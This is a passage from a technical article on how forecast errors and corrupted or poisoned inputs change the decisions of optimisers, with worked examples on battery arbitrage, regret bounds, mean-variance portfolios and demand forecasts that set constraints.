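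The cost of each jump depends on the reduced cost at the true prices, even though the plan jumps according to the reduced cost at the forecast prices. Moving from buying first to staying idle gives up €3 per MWh on 10 MWh, or €30. Moving from staying idle to selling first costs €5 per MWh (the €4 spread plus €1 of wear), which adds another €50.

These thresholds determine how far the inputs can change before the plan does. Suppose the earlier linear model, with its 100 weights of €0.40, forecasts the battery's spread directly. If an attacker changes every input by ε in the direction that lowers the spread, the spread falls by €40 × ε. The battery goes idle at ε = 0.075 and reverses at ε = 0.125. Independent random errors of 0.125 standard deviations would change the spread by about €0.50, one sixth of the change needed to idle the battery.

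Poisoned training records also change the plan in jumps. In the earlier example of a model trained on 1,000 records, one false price from a very windy day changed the difference between the forecasts for a very windy hour and a very calm one by €1.80. If the battery's cheap early hour is very windy and its expensive later hour is very calm, that record cuts the forecast spread from €4 to €2.20, and the plan stays the same. A second such record cuts the spread to €0.40, and the battery stays idle. A third takes it to −€1.40, and the battery trades in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues combine influence functions with reduced costs to find training records that have this kind of effect.

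### Why a uniform error can be harmless

Adding €20 to both forecasts produces an average error nearly eight times that of the d = 2.6 case, but the plan is the same. Every permitted plan for this battery buys exactly as much as it sells, so x₁ + x₂ = 0. Adding an amount t to both prices changes the forecast profit of a plan by

t(x₁ + x₂) = 0

The same argument applies to a factory that must use a fixed total Q over the day. Shifting every forecast price by t adds tQ to the forecast bill of every permitted plan, so the cheapest plan stays the cheapest. A factory that could cut its total production would respond differently, because a higher forecast would make producing less look attractive.

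Energy losses also prevent a uniform error in the forecast prices from cancelling exactly. In the battery model from *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026), a battery with the 90% efficiency mentioned earlier buys 1.11 MWh and sells 0.90 MWh for each MWh it stores. With prices of €50 and €70 and wear of €1, it earns 63.00 − 55.56 − 1 = €6.44 per MWh stored. Each euro added to both prices reduces this by about €0.21, because the battery buys more energy than it sells. Adding €20 to both forecast prices therefore leaves the plan unchanged, but adding €31 makes the trade appear unprofitable.

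### An upper limit on regret

The size of a jump has a limit, which follows from the fact that the chosen plan is the best one under the forecast. For a plan that minimises cost, regret is

R = c·x\*(ĉ) − c·x\*(c)

Adding and subtracting the same terms at the forecast prices gives

R = (c − ĉ)·(x\*(ĉ) − x\*(c)) + ĉ·(x\*(ĉ) − x\*(c))

The last term cannot be positive, because x\*(ĉ) has the lowest cost at prices ĉ. Therefore

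R ≤ (c − ĉ)·(x\*(ĉ) − x\*(c))

and so regret is at most the largest price error multiplied by the total volume moved. The volume moved is the change in each hour's purchases or sales, added up over all hours. Liu gives this proof for linear programmes. The argument uses only the optimality of the two plans, so it does not depend on corners or cones.

For a plan that maximises profit, the two plans in the bracket swap places and the operating cost k(x) cancels out. At d = 2.6, the battery switches from buying 10 MWh to selling 10 MWh in the earlier hour, and does the opposite in the later hour. These changes total 40 MWh, so regret is at most 2.60 × 40 = €104. The actual regret is €80. It is €24 below the limit because, at the forecast prices, the chosen plan of selling first appears to earn €2, while the plan that is best at the true prices, buying first, appears to lose €22.

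Liu also lists a property that explains the steady rise in the table: regret never falls as an error grows in a fixed direction away from the true prices. Regret can fall when a corruption is added to a forecast that is already wrong, because the corruption may push the forecast back towards the true prices.

A similar limit applies to the extra loss from corruption:

L ≤ (c − c̃)·(x\*(ĉ) − x\*(c̃))

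The price error in this formula is the gap between the corrupted forecast and the true price. It includes any error already in the honest forecast, so the size of the corruption alone does not limit the loss. Suppose the honest forecast is €52.49 then €51.51, and the true prices are €50 then €54. The forecast spread is −€0.98, so the battery stays idle. If corruption raises the first forecast price by two cents and lowers the second by two cents, the spread becomes −€1.02, the battery sells first, and the operator loses €50. Each corrupted price is off by €2.51, of which €2.49 was already in the honest forecast.

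### How a 5% error can exceed the whole profit

The battery's result is consistent with the limit on regret, even though a 5% error wiped out more than the whole profit. This can happen because the error applies to the full price of everything traded, while the profit is a small difference between large sums. The battery's regret of €80 is about 8% of the €1,040 of purchases and sales under the best plan, but 267% of the €30 profit.

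Margins can be even thinner in real markets. Serafin and Weron (2024), in *Loss functions in regression models*, simulated a battery making up to one trade a day in the German day-ahead market from 2021 to 2024. With an assumed operating cost of €100 for each charge and discharge, trading was barely profitable in 2021 and 2023, even with the best of their forecasting models. When costs use up nearly all the spread, a small extra loss on each trade is enough to make the year unprofitable.

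Flexible equipment also moves more volume when its plan changes. A factory that must run at full power in every hour has only one permitted plan, so forecast errors cannot cost it money. If the two-hour battery could move 20 MWh instead of 10, its profit would double to €60 and its loss from reversing would double to €100, leaving the ratio of loss to profit the same. In practice the ratio may get worse, because the extra capacity has to trade in hours with smaller price differences. After trading the hours at €50 and €54, a larger battery might add a trade between €51 and €53. That trade earns €1 per MWh after wear, and an error of just over €0.50 in each price cancels it.

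The error needed to change the plan also depends on how close the forecast is to a boundary. With a forecast spread of €4, reversing the battery takes an error of €2.50 in each price. With a forecast spread of €1.60, it takes an error of only €1.30 in each. The loss at true prices of €50 and €54 is €80 in both cases. Reversing the battery therefore takes the least corruption on days when the forecast spread is small, and it does the most damage if the true spread on those days is large.

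### How stored energy carries a mistake forward

A bad decision in one hour changes what the battery can do later. Each sale leaves less energy for the following hours, and each purchase leaves less room. Optimisers account for this by giving stored energy a future value. Leaving out losses and wear, the best forecast profit from hour t onwards with S MWh in storage is

Vₜ(S) = max over q of {ĉₜ·q + Vₜ₊₁(S − q)}

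where q is the amount sold in hour t, or bought if q is negative. Falezza (2026), in *When Forecast Accuracy Fails*, uses a version of this equation to re-plan a battery's trades every 15 minutes. The term Vₜ₊₁ depends on all the later price forecasts, so a wrong forecast for the evening can change what the battery does at noon.

Suppose a battery operator has bought 10 MWh at €50/MWh and can sell it at €54/MWh in the next hour or €60/MWh in the hour after that, with no chance to recharge in between. The forecast for the second hour is correct, but a corrupted forecast of €61/MWh for the first hour makes the optimiser sell all the energy then, at €54/MWh. The operator earns €60 less than it would have by waiting. Repairing the data feed after the sale doesn't recover that money, because the battery has nothing left to sell in the second hour.

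The rule that a battery must return to its starting level can force a second trade. If the two-hour battery has already sold 10 MWh at €50, it must buy 10 MWh in the later hour, even if the operator has since discovered the fault and knows the price will be €54. Leaving the battery empty would postpone the purchase to the next day, at a price nobody yet knows. Re-planning can prevent further mistakes, but each new plan must start with the energy the last one left in the battery.

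### When regret shrinks faster than forecast error

The upper limit is the worst-case loss for an error of a given size. The average loss over many ordinary days can be much smaller, because most days may be far from any boundary. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) proved a mathematical version of this in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*.

Let g be the gap in true expected cost between the best corner and the next best. Hu and colleagues limit how often small gaps occur by assuming that the probability of g lying between zero and t is at most proportional to tᵅ, for some α ≥ 0. A larger α means fewer cases close to a boundary. They note that α = 1 holds under fairly general conditions, roughly when g is as likely to fall near zero as in other ranges of similar width.

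A forecast error of size e can change the plan only when the gap is roughly e or less, allowing for the size of the plan. The share of such cases is proportional to eᵅ. By the limit above, the loss in each case is at most proportional to e. Average regret is therefore proportional to e¹⁺ᵅ. With α = 1, halving the forecast error cuts average regret to a quarter.

In one of their examples, the decision is a number between −1 and 1, and its cost per unit, x, is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The best decision is 1 when x is negative and −1 when it is positive. If the forecast of x is always too low by 0.1, the decision is wrong only when x lies between 0 and 0.1, which is 5% of cases. A wrong decision adds 2x to the cost, which averages 0.1 across those cases, so the average regret over all cases is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. If the forecast is too low by 0.2 instead, the average regret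 rises to 0.02.

In simulations of this example with 32 to 2,048 training records, doubling the data roughly halved the average regret of an ordinary predict-then-optimise model. The general limit would guarantee a reduction of only about 30%. A model trained directly to reduce regret improved more slowly than the ordinary model. These results assume that the model can represent the true relationship between inputs and costs. When the researchers fitted straight-line models to a curved relationship in a route-planning test, training directly to reduce regret did better than ordinary training.

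The assumption about small gaps concerns cases that arise naturally, but an attacker can choose or alter the cases. In the same example, suppose an attacker can change the forecast by up to 0.1 in either direction.

| How the 0.1 error occurs | Average loss per affected case |
|---|---|
| Always in the same direction, in every case | 0.005 |
| In the harmful direction, in every case | 0.01 |
| In the harmful direction, only when x is within 0.1 of zero | 0.1 |
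| In the harmful direction, only when x is almost 0.1 from zero | 0.2 |

An attacker who chooses the harmful direction each time only doubles the loss, which is still proportional to the square of the error. Choosing which cases to attack has a much larger effect, because the loss per attacked case is then proportional to the error itself. In the last row, this loss equals the upper limit of 0.2, which is the error of 0.1 multiplied by the change of 2 in the decision. An attacker would not know x exactly, but could estimate from public forecasts which days are likely to have thin spreads.

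More training data does not remove this problem, because it usually reduces the forecast error on uncorrupted inputs but leaves the attacker's allowance ε unchanged. The favourable result is more relevant to accidental faults that are unrelated to how close the day's plans are. A slightly miscalibrated sensor, for example, will cause a loss only occasionally, on days with a near tie.

### What ordinary price forecasts show

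If the geometry matters in practice, a forecast's average error should be an imperfect guide to trading profit even with uncorrupted data. Hirsch and Ziel give an extreme example. For a battery that fully charges in one hour and makes one purchase and one sale a day, the forecast only has to identify the cheapest and most expensive hours, in an order the battery can use. The forecasts for the other hours can be far from the truth, provided they stay between the forecasts for those two hours. The same forecasts led to poor bids for batteries that needed two or four hours to charge, because those batteries depend on more hours.

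Falezza tested five price forecasts on a simulated battery in the German intraday market from 2023 to 2025. He compared their average error with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of time slots that a forecast puts in the right price order minus the share it puts in the wrong order.

| Forecast | Average error, €/MWh | Kendall's τ | Share of perfect-foresight revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0.00 | 1.000 | 100.0% |
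| Blend of learned model and day-ahead prices | 1.30 | 0.948 | 99.7% |
| Based on day-ahead prices | 2.22 | 0.928 | 99.5% |
| Learned model | 2.75 | 0.918 | 99.2% |
| Yesterday's prices | 30.10 | 0.000 | 32.8% |

The blended forecast had less than half the error of the learned model but earned only 0.5 percentage points more. We would expect this from the cones, since most of the remaining errors did not change a valuable trade. Falezza goes further and argues that price order, not average error, is the main predictor of revenue. The table alone does not support that claim, because ranking the five forecasts by average error gives the same order as ranking them by revenue.

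He also ran 24,000 simulations with artificial forecasts, and revenue levelled off near its maximum once τ reached about 0.85 to 0.95. These forecasts mixed true prices with random noise, so their errors also grew as their ordering got worse. When he used methods that kept the full range of prices, revenue levelled off at a τ between 0.95 and 0.99. Correct price order is also not enough when trading has a cost. A forecast of €50 and €50.50 puts the two-hour battery's prices in the right order, but the battery stays idle because the forecast gap is too small to cover the cost of trading.

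Serafin and Weron tested the importance of the spread's sign more directly, by changing what their models minimised during training. Their directional loss for a true spread y and a forecast ŷ is

|y − ŷ| + max(0, −3yŷ)

The second term applies only when the forecast has the wrong sign. If the true spread is 4, forecasts of 9 and −1 are both wrong by 5, but the loss is 5 for the first and 17 for the second. Across the four years, models trained on this loss were among the most consistent in profit per trade and in profit relative to its variability, but models that minimised squared error earned the most in total during the 2022 energy crisis.

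Profit per trade can mislead as a measure. In 2021 some models earned more per trade than perfect foresight, because they skipped trades whose spread passed the trading threshold but did not cover the €100 operating cost. The study also compares the models only by profit, so it does not show how much the directional loss reduced statistical accuracy.

Accuracy in the hours when a battery trades seems to matter too. *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* (2024) compared ways of choosing between models that forecast a range of possible prices. Choosing models by how reliably their ranges covered the true price in the trading hours gave the highest profit per trade. But Hirsch and Ziel caution that taking bid limits from such ranges can reward a forecaster for making the ranges too wide.

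Other evidence suggests that ordinary forecast accuracy does affect profit. *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026) found that larger forecast errors went with lower battery profits, especially under more aggressive trading strategies. It contrasts this with studies of the day-ahead market, which found only modest correlations. *Risk-aware battery arbitrage optimisation using Quantile-Based Price Forecast Error Adjustment* (Imannezhad, Soederberg and colleagues, 2026) simulated a battery in Australia on 12 days in 2025. Plans based on the market operator's price forecasts earned about 55% of the revenue available with perfect foresight. The paper also cites an earlier estimate that short-term forecast errors reduce annual revenue by 20% to 64%, with the largest effect on batteries that store only a short period's output.

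These findings are compatible with the geometry, because a better model usually reduces both the average error and the error in the forecast spreads, so the two errors often move together in uncorrupted data. Corruption can make them move separately, so an operator who watches only average accuracy could overreact to a harmless uniform error and miss a smaller one that reverses the main spread.

### Plans with whole-number decisions

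Many plans include choices that cannot be fractional, such as whether to start a machine or which route a lorry takes. Liu notes that the division into cones still applies, because the set of candidate plans is finite and each plan is best for its own cone of forecasts. The upper limit on regret also holds, since its proof requires only that each plan is optimal for its own prices.

The distances are harder to calculate because a solver's reduced costs describe a version of the problem that allows fractions, and the true boundary may be somewhere else. Finding it means comparing the chosen plan with other complete plans. The jumps can also involve more hours at once. If a machine must run for at least four hours after it starts, a small change in the forecast for one hour can move the start time, which shifts the electricity use of the whole run.

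## Portfolios: how the optimiser magnifies differences between similar assets

A linear plan stays the same over a range of forecasts and then jumps. Funds that balance return against risk usually use a different kind of optimiser, whose plan changes whenever the forecast does. Most forecast errors change the plan only modestly, but when two assets are very similar, a small error in the difference between their forecasts can make the fund buy a very large amount of one and bet against the other.

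### Mean-variance weights and the cost of an error

The standard method, called mean-variance optimisation, dates from a 1952 paper by Harry Markowitz. Let μ list the expected excess return of each asset, meaning its expected return above the interest on cash. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each return varies and how closely the returns move together. The plan w gives the fraction of the fund in each asset, with the rest in cash. A negative fraction is a short position, in which the fund borrows an asset and sells it. The risk-adjusted value of the plan is

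U(w) = w·μ − (γ/2)wᵀΣw

where γ sets how heavily the investor penalises risk. At the best plan, a small change in any holding leaves U unchanged, so μ − γΣw = 0 and

w = (1/γ)Σ⁻¹μ

Now suppose the forecast is μ + δ, where δ is the error in the expected returns (in the earlier sections it was the change in the inputs). The holdings change by (1/γ)Σ⁻¹δ. Moving away from the best plan by Δw lowers the value by (γ/2)ΔwᵀΣΔw, so the error costs

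(1/2γ)δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

The cost grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the cost to a quarter. The inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ determines which errors cost the most. Any covariance matrix can be split into combinations of assets whose returns are uncorrelated. These combinations are called eigenvectors, and the variance of each is its eigenvalue. The cost formula divides the squared error in each combination by that combination's variance, so the same error costs most in the combination with the least risk. A matrix whose largest eigenvalue is many times its smallest is called ill-conditioned.

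### Two shares that move together

Suppose a fund can invest in two shares, each with a true expected excess return of 5% and a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return) of 20%. Their correlation is 0.95, and γ = 2. The best plan puts 32% of the fund in each share and keeps 36% in cash. The table shows the effect of corrupted forecasts. Its figures for returns, volatility and value all use the true expected returns.

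| | Forecasts 5%, 5% | Forecasts 6%, 6% | Forecasts 6%, 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.38, 0.38 | 2.82, −2.18 |
| Expected return | 3.2% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Volatility | 12.7% | 15.2% | 20.3% |
| Risk-adjusted value | 1.60% | 1.54% | −0.90% |
| Cost of the error | none | 0.06 points | 2.50 points |

Each forecast is wrong by one percentage point in both corrupted cases, but the loss is 39 times as large when the two errors have opposite signs. The factor of 39 is the ratio of the two eigenvalues, 0.078 for buying both shares and 0.002 for buying one and shorting the other.

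The optimiser takes large positions because the second combination has low risk. Buying €1 of the first share and shorting €1 of the second has a volatility of only 6.3% of that €1, because most of the two shares' movements cancel. With forecasts of 6% and 4%, the pair appears to earn 2% a year, or 0.32 per unit of volatility, while holding the two shares together really earns 0.25. This false trade therefore looks better than holding both shares, and it has so little risk per euro that the optimiser makes it very large.

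The effect depends strongly on the correlation. In each row below, the forecasts are again 6% and 4%, and both true expected returns are 5%.

| Correlation | Holdings | Best possible value | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75, 0.50 | 3.1% | 0.1 points |
| 0.50 | 0.67, 0.17 | 2.1% | 0.3 points |
| 0.95 | 2.82, −2.18 | 1.6% | 2.5 points |
| 0.99 | 12.81, −12.19 | 1.6% | 12.5 points |

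At a correlation of 0.95, opposite errors of 0.8 points in the two forecasts are enough to reduce the value to zero, the same as holding only cash.

The two-hour battery had a similar weakness, since a uniform error did not change its trades but an error that changed the sign of the spread reversed them. A uniform error costs this fund a little because the fund can choose how much to keep in cash. If it had to invest everything in the two shares, adding the same amount to both forecasts would not change its plan.

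### Risk-adjusted value and money lost

A risk-adjusted value of −0.9% means that an investor with this attitude to risk would accept a certain return 0.9 points below cash instead of holding the portfolio. It is not a predicted loss, since the fund's expected return is still 3.2% above cash. An investor with a smaller γ would assign the same holdings a higher risk-adjusted value.

The gain or loss in a given year depends mostly on which share does better. Compared with the best plan, the corrupted one holds 2.5 times the fund's value more in the first share and the same amount less in the second. It therefore returns 15.8 percentage points less than the best plan if the second share beats the first by 6.3 points, a typical gap, and 15.8 points more if the first share wins by as much. Assuming normally distributed returns, the chance of earning less than cash in a year rises from 40% to 44%.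 The loss that the fund should expect to exceed one year in twenty rises from 18% to 30%.

The fund is certain to pay trading costs, however. Switching from the best plan to the corrupted one means trading shares worth five times the fund's value. If trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded, the fund pays 0.5% of its value to enter the false positions and another 0.5% to leave them.

The expected return also falls when the true expected returns differ and the corruption reverses their order. Suppose the true expected returns are 4% and 6%, but the forecasts are 6% and 4%. The fund's true expected return is then 1.8% a year below cash, while the best plan would earn 8.2% above it.

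### Corruption and ordinary estimation error

Forecasts of returns are usually wrong before any corruption occurs. If the honest forecast already has an error δ₀ and the corruption adds δ, the extra loss, measured in risk-adjusted value, is

L = (1/2γ)(2δ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹δ + δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The first term can have either sign. For example, suppose the honest forecasts for the two shares are 6% and 4%, and a corruption changes them to 7% and 3%. The total cost rises from 2.5 to 10 points, so the one-point corruption costs 7.5 points, compared with 2.5 on its own. A corruption that pushed the forecasts back to 5% and 5% would have saved 2.5 points.

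A single bad record can cause a substantial loss. Suppose the forecast for each share is its average monthly return over ten years, multiplied by 12. Recording one monthly return for the first share 10 points too high raises its yearly forecast by one point. If the covariance matrix stays the same, the holdings move from 0.32 in each share to 1.60 in the first and −0.90 in the second. If the uncorrupted forecasts were correct, the loss is 0.64 points, or 40% of the best possible value.

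Ordinary sampling error is less dangerous than the magnification suggests, because it tends to be small in the difference between the two shares' expected returns, where even small errors are expensive. Ten years of data typically leave an error of about 6 points in the average of the two expected returns, but only about 2 points in the difference. A data fault that raises only one of the two forecasts by 6 points costs 23 points of value, compared with 2.3 points for the same 6-point error in both forecasts.

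Even so, ordinary sampling error causes large losses. With N assets, M years of data and a known covariance matrix, the average loss is N/(2γM). For the two shares and ten years of data, this is 5 points, about three times the value of the best plan. The average loss doesn't depend on the correlation, because errors in the low-risk combinations are smaller, which exactly offsets the larger loss that an error of a given size causes there.

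### What the portfolio studies found

The problem's usual name, error maximisation, comes from the investment practitioner Richard Michaud. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (1989), he argued that the main fault of mean-variance optimisation is its tendency to maximise the effects of errors in its inputs. Without limits on the holdings, he wrote, it can do worse than splitting the money equally. *Efficient Asset Management* (1998) describes the resulting portfolios as "error maximized". The term also covers the optimiser's tendency to pick assets whose returns the forecast overstates, which is why *Computing efficient frontiers* calls estimates of portfolio performance optimistically biased.

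Best and Grauer (1991), in *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*, changed the expected return of one asset at a time. When the weights only had to sum to one, the portfolio's weights, expected return and variance could all be extremely sensitive to the change. When short positions were also ruled out, a surprisingly small increase in one asset's expected return removed half of the securities from the portfolio but barely changed the portfolio's expected return and risk.

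The example of the two shares shows how both findings can be true. If the fund can't take short positions, forecasts of 5.13% and 4.87% are enough to make the optimiser drop the second share. But the two shares behave almost identically, so moving a fully invested fund from half in each to everything in the first raises volatility only from 19.7% to 20%. A large change in holdings is therefore poor evidence of a large loss unless the fund can also take large short positions.

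Chopra and Ziemba (1993), in *The Effect of Errors in Means, Variances, and Covariances on Optimal Portfolio Choice*, measured how much errors in different inputs reduced a portfolio's value to the investor. They altered estimates based on monthly returns from 1980 to 1989 for ten randomly selected shares in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Errors in expected returns reduced this value by over ten times as much as errors in variances, and over twenty times as much as errors in covariances.

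Those ratios come from one group of shares and need not hold for others. When assets are nearly identical, a small error in the covariance matrix can cause a larger loss than an error in expected returns. Suppose the fund correctly forecasts the two shares' expected returns at 6% and 4%, but estimates their correlation at 0.99 when it is really 0.95. It takes positions of 12.81 and −12.19, and its risk-adjusted value falls from 4.1% to about −36%. If it had the correlation right but forecast returns of 7% and 3%, the value would fall by only 2.5 points.

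### Equal weighting as a test

*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) is the best-known test of whether the benefits of optimisation outweigh its errors. It compares 14 portfolio models with equal weighting, which puts the same share of the fund in each of N assets and needs no forecast. The test uses seven sets of monthly returns, calculating each model's weights from the previous 120 months and applying them to the next month's returns. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios (average excess return divided by its volatility) for the basic mean-variance model and equal weighting.

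| Data | Mean-variance with hindsight | Mean-variance on past data | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International stock indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US shares grouped by size and value, four-factor set | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

The hindsight column uses averages and covariances from the whole period, so it shows the gain over equal weighting that would be available without estimation error. In these three data sets, estimation error more than cancelled that gain. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal weighting on Sharpe ratio, risk-adjusted return or the amount of trading. The journal version, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), reaches the same conclusion. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) replicated the study and found that equal weighting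 is still hard to beat.

In the data on US industries, the mean-variance weights ranged from −322% to 145% when calculated with hindsight, and from about −3,800,000% to 970,000% when calculated from past data. Ill-conditioning explains only part of these extremes, because the study also rescaled each portfolio so that its risky assets added up to 100%. For example, if the optimiser chooses holdings of 2.51 and −2.49, they add up to 0.02, and rescaling turns them into 125.5 and −124.5. A real fund that kept the rest of its money in cash would hold the original, smaller positions.

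DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the optimiser would need. If the covariance matrix is known and only the expected returns are estimated, mean-variance optimisation beats equal weighting on average when

S\*² − Sₑ² > N/M

Here S\* is the Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio, Sₑ is that of equal weighting, and M is the number of months of data. The term N/M comes from the average loss from sampling error given above. With 25 assets and 120 months, it is 0.21, so the best portfolio would need a monthly Sharpe ratio above 0.46 even if equal weighting had a Sharpe ratio of zero. The condition is harder to meet when the covariance matrix must also be estimated. For US stock data, they put the required history at about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and more than 6,000 months (500 years) for 50.

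This result assumes that the fund forecasts each asset's return as the average of its past returns. A model that predicts returns more accurately from other information could need far less data.

### A dispute over similar assets

Mark Kritzman argued in 2006 that error maximisation is hype. He gave two examples, one using eight country stock indexes with nearly identical expected returns and the other using four indexes whose estimates differed widely. *Error Maximization*, a chapter in a book for practitioners, also calls it a fallacy that optimised portfolios are hypersensitive to input errors, although it accepts that optimisers put too much money in assets with overestimated returns.

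Michaud (2019), in *Comment on: Kritzman, M. 2006, "Are Optimizers Error Maximizers?"*, tested Kritzman's examples by simulation. He treated Kritzman's estimates as the truth, generated 60 months of artificial returns from them, optimised on those returns, and scored the portfolio against the original estimates. These are the average results for the eight countries, as yearly risk-adjusted values:

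| Risk aversion | Optimised on true values | Equal weights | Optimised on simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.0 |

The second and third columns support part of Kritzman's case. At the lower levels of risk aversion, equal weighting does almost as well as the best plan, so choosing the wrong mixture of similar assets need not be expensive. But the optimiser using estimated inputs does much worse than either, even though the assets are similar. In the four-index example, Michaud found that the optimiser using estimated inputs did about as well as equal weighting. He heads an investment firm and recommends a competing method named after him, although the simulation follows a standard design from the 1980s.

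### Position limits

Most funds have rules that prevent the extreme portfolios. If the two-share fund cannot take short positions, forecasts of 6% and 4% lead it to put 75% in the first share and nothing in the second. This portfolio's true risk-adjusted value is 1.5%, only 0.1 percentage points below that of the best plan. Without the rule, the same error reduced the value by 2.5 points.

DeMiguel and colleagues show that banning short positions gives the same plan as raising the expected returns of the assets the fund would otherwise short. Here, an optimiser allowed to short would choose the same 75% and 0% if the second forecast were 5.7% instead of 4%, which would close most of the false gap.

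Jagannathan and Ma proved a related result in 2003 for portfolios that minimise variance and ignore expected returns. *A Note on "Risk reduction in large portfolios"*, by Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang, restates that limiting holdings gives the same portfolio as optimising without limits on an adjusted covariance matrix. Ruling out short positions is equivalent to reducing some of the estimated covariances, which are often extreme because of sampling error. The 2003 paper's title calls the constraints "wrong" because the truly best portfolio might include short positions.

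*Extreme mean-variance solutions* argues that extreme portfolios are caused more by leaving out realistic constraints than by estimation error. Both explanations apply in the example, because the optimiser produces an extreme portfolio only when there is a false difference between the assets and the constraints allow a large bet on it.

Limits change how the plan responds to forecast errors as well as how far it can move. *Sensitivity Analysis for Mean-Variance Portfolio Problems* shows that, with limits in place, the best plan is piecewise linear in the expected returns. For the two shares, each extra point of opposite error initially adds 2.5 to the first holding, but only 0.125 once the second holding reaches zero. The rate of change drops at that limit, but the holdings don't jump as they would in a linear programme when the solution moves from one corner to another.

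This protection makes the fund worse off when the difference is real. If the true expected returns are 6% and 4%, the fund's risk-adjusted value is 2.25% when it can't take short positions and 4.1% when it can. In the tests by DeMiguel and colleagues, the basic mean-variance model was still unreliable with short positions ruled out, and its Sharpe ratio was lower than that of equal weighting in four of the six data sets they report. The minimum-variance portfolio with the same rule beat equal weighting in four of the six, though at most one of those differences was statistically significant.

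### Shrinkage

Shrinkage moves the estimates towards a common value before the optimiser uses them. If the fund moves forecasts of 6% and 4% halfway towards their average, they become 5.5% and 4.5%. If both true expected returns are 5%, this cuts the cost of the error from 2.5 points to 0.625. But if the original forecasts were right, shrinking them creates a cost of 0.625 points.

The fund can also shrink the covariances. If it uses a correlation of 0.5 instead of the true 0.95, the corrupted forecasts lead to holdings of 0.67 and 0.17, with a true risk-adjusted value of 1.43%, compared with −0.90% under the correct correlation. The lower correlation makes betting on one share against the other look riskier, so the optimiser takes a smaller position.

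Studies report different gains from shrinkage. *Massaging Mean-Variance Inputs* tested three versions on 16 country indexes of stocks, bonds and cash in the 1980s. All three gave higher returns, lower variance and more final wealth than unadjusted optimisation. DeMiguel and colleagues found only a slight improvement from a similar method, because the resulting weights were still far too extreme. The two findings are compatible, because shrinkage can improve on a very bad portfolio and still not beat equal weighting.

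A minimum-variance portfolio ignores expected returns altogether, which is an extreme form of shrinkage. In the international data, its weight on the world stock index stayed between −140% and 124%, while the mean-variance weight went below −80,000% and above 80,000%. Corrupted return forecasts do not affect a minimum-variance portfolio, though corrupted covariances do.

### Learned return forecasts

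Machine learning can improve the forecasts, but the portfolio calculation still uses the inverse covariance matrix. Yuan and Zhou, in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, show that equal weighting becomes the best rule as the number of assets grows, if a single factor drives all returns and the remaining risks can be diversified away. They also find that, with many assets, a fund can beat equal weighting by combining it with a machine-learning portfolio, provided that portfolio is itself profitable. The equal-weighted part needs no forecast, so a corrupted input cannot change its weights.

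Didisheim, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity in Factor Pricing Models*, challenge the view that more parameters must mean more harmful estimation error. They prove that the expected Sharpe ratio of certain machine-learning models on new data rises with the number of parameters, and they report the same pattern in US stock returns, even with more factors than training observations. This is a result about average performance on new data. How such a model's portfolio responds to a corrupted input depends on the model's Jacobian J, the table of sensitivities from the second section. If the inputs change by Δz and the honest forecast was correct, the loss is approximately

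(1/2γ)(JΔz)ᵀΣ⁻¹(JΔz)

Corrupted inputs therefore do the most damage when they move the forecasts for similar assets apart. Suppose a model raises both shares' forecasts by 2 points for each standard deviation of a market-wide signal, and each share's forecast by 2 points for each standard deviation of its own signal. An error of half a standard deviation in the market signal costs the two-share fund 0.06 points. The same error in one share's own signal costs 0.64 points, and opposite errors of this size in the two shares' signals cost 2.5 points.

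An attacker who knows J and Σ can calculate the worst combination directly.

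## Forecasts that set quantities, and penalties that are unequal

The battery and the fund could always carry out their plans, because the forecast changed only how profitable each plan looked. Other forecasts predict quantities that limit which plans are possible, such as the demand an electricity supplier must meet or the power a wind farm can deliver. If such a forecast is wrong, the plan may be impossible to carry out, and fixing it at short notice can cost far more than planning correctly would have.

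### When the plan cannot be carried out

Let q be the unknown quantities and X(q) the set of plans that are feasible under them. The optimiser picks the best plan in X(q̂), the set that is feasible under the forecast q̂, but the operator can only carry out a plan in X(q).

Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* that overestimating a constraint parameter has different effects from underestimating it. Suppose a van can carry 1,000 kg. If its parcels are forecast to weigh 980 kg but weigh 1,030 kg, the plan is infeasible and the driver has to leave some behind. If they are forecast to weigh 1,030 kg but weigh 980 kg, the forecast rules out the best plan and the planner leaves out a parcel that would have fitted.

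The operator usually repairs an infeasible plan by paying for a correction, called recourse, such as a second van or emergency electricity. The realised cost is then

k(x) + r(x, q)

where k(x) is the cost of the plan as scheduled and r(x, q) is the cost of the cheapest repair once the true quantities are known.

The earlier limit on regret, price error multiplied by volume moved, does not apply when the forecast sets quantities. Its proof assumed that both the chosen plan and the truly best plan were permitted under the forecast. For an operator who knew every price exactly, the formula would give a maximum loss of zero, however badly the operator misjudged demand. The loss now depends on the size of the shortfall and the price of repairing it. In Kortmann and Cramer's factory, by contrast, a corrupted price forecast can raise the electricity bill, but the plan still meets the day's production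 target.

### The same error in two directions

Suppose true demand is 100 MWh and the operator schedules the forecast plus a 2 MWh safety buffer. Each surplus MWh costs €20, and each missing MWh costs €1,000 in emergency purchases. The table leaves out the ordinary cost of supplying the 100 MWh.

| Forecast, MWh | Scheduled, MWh | Result | Cost of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 107 | 7 MWh surplus | €140 |
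| 100 | 102 | 2 MWh surplus | €40 |
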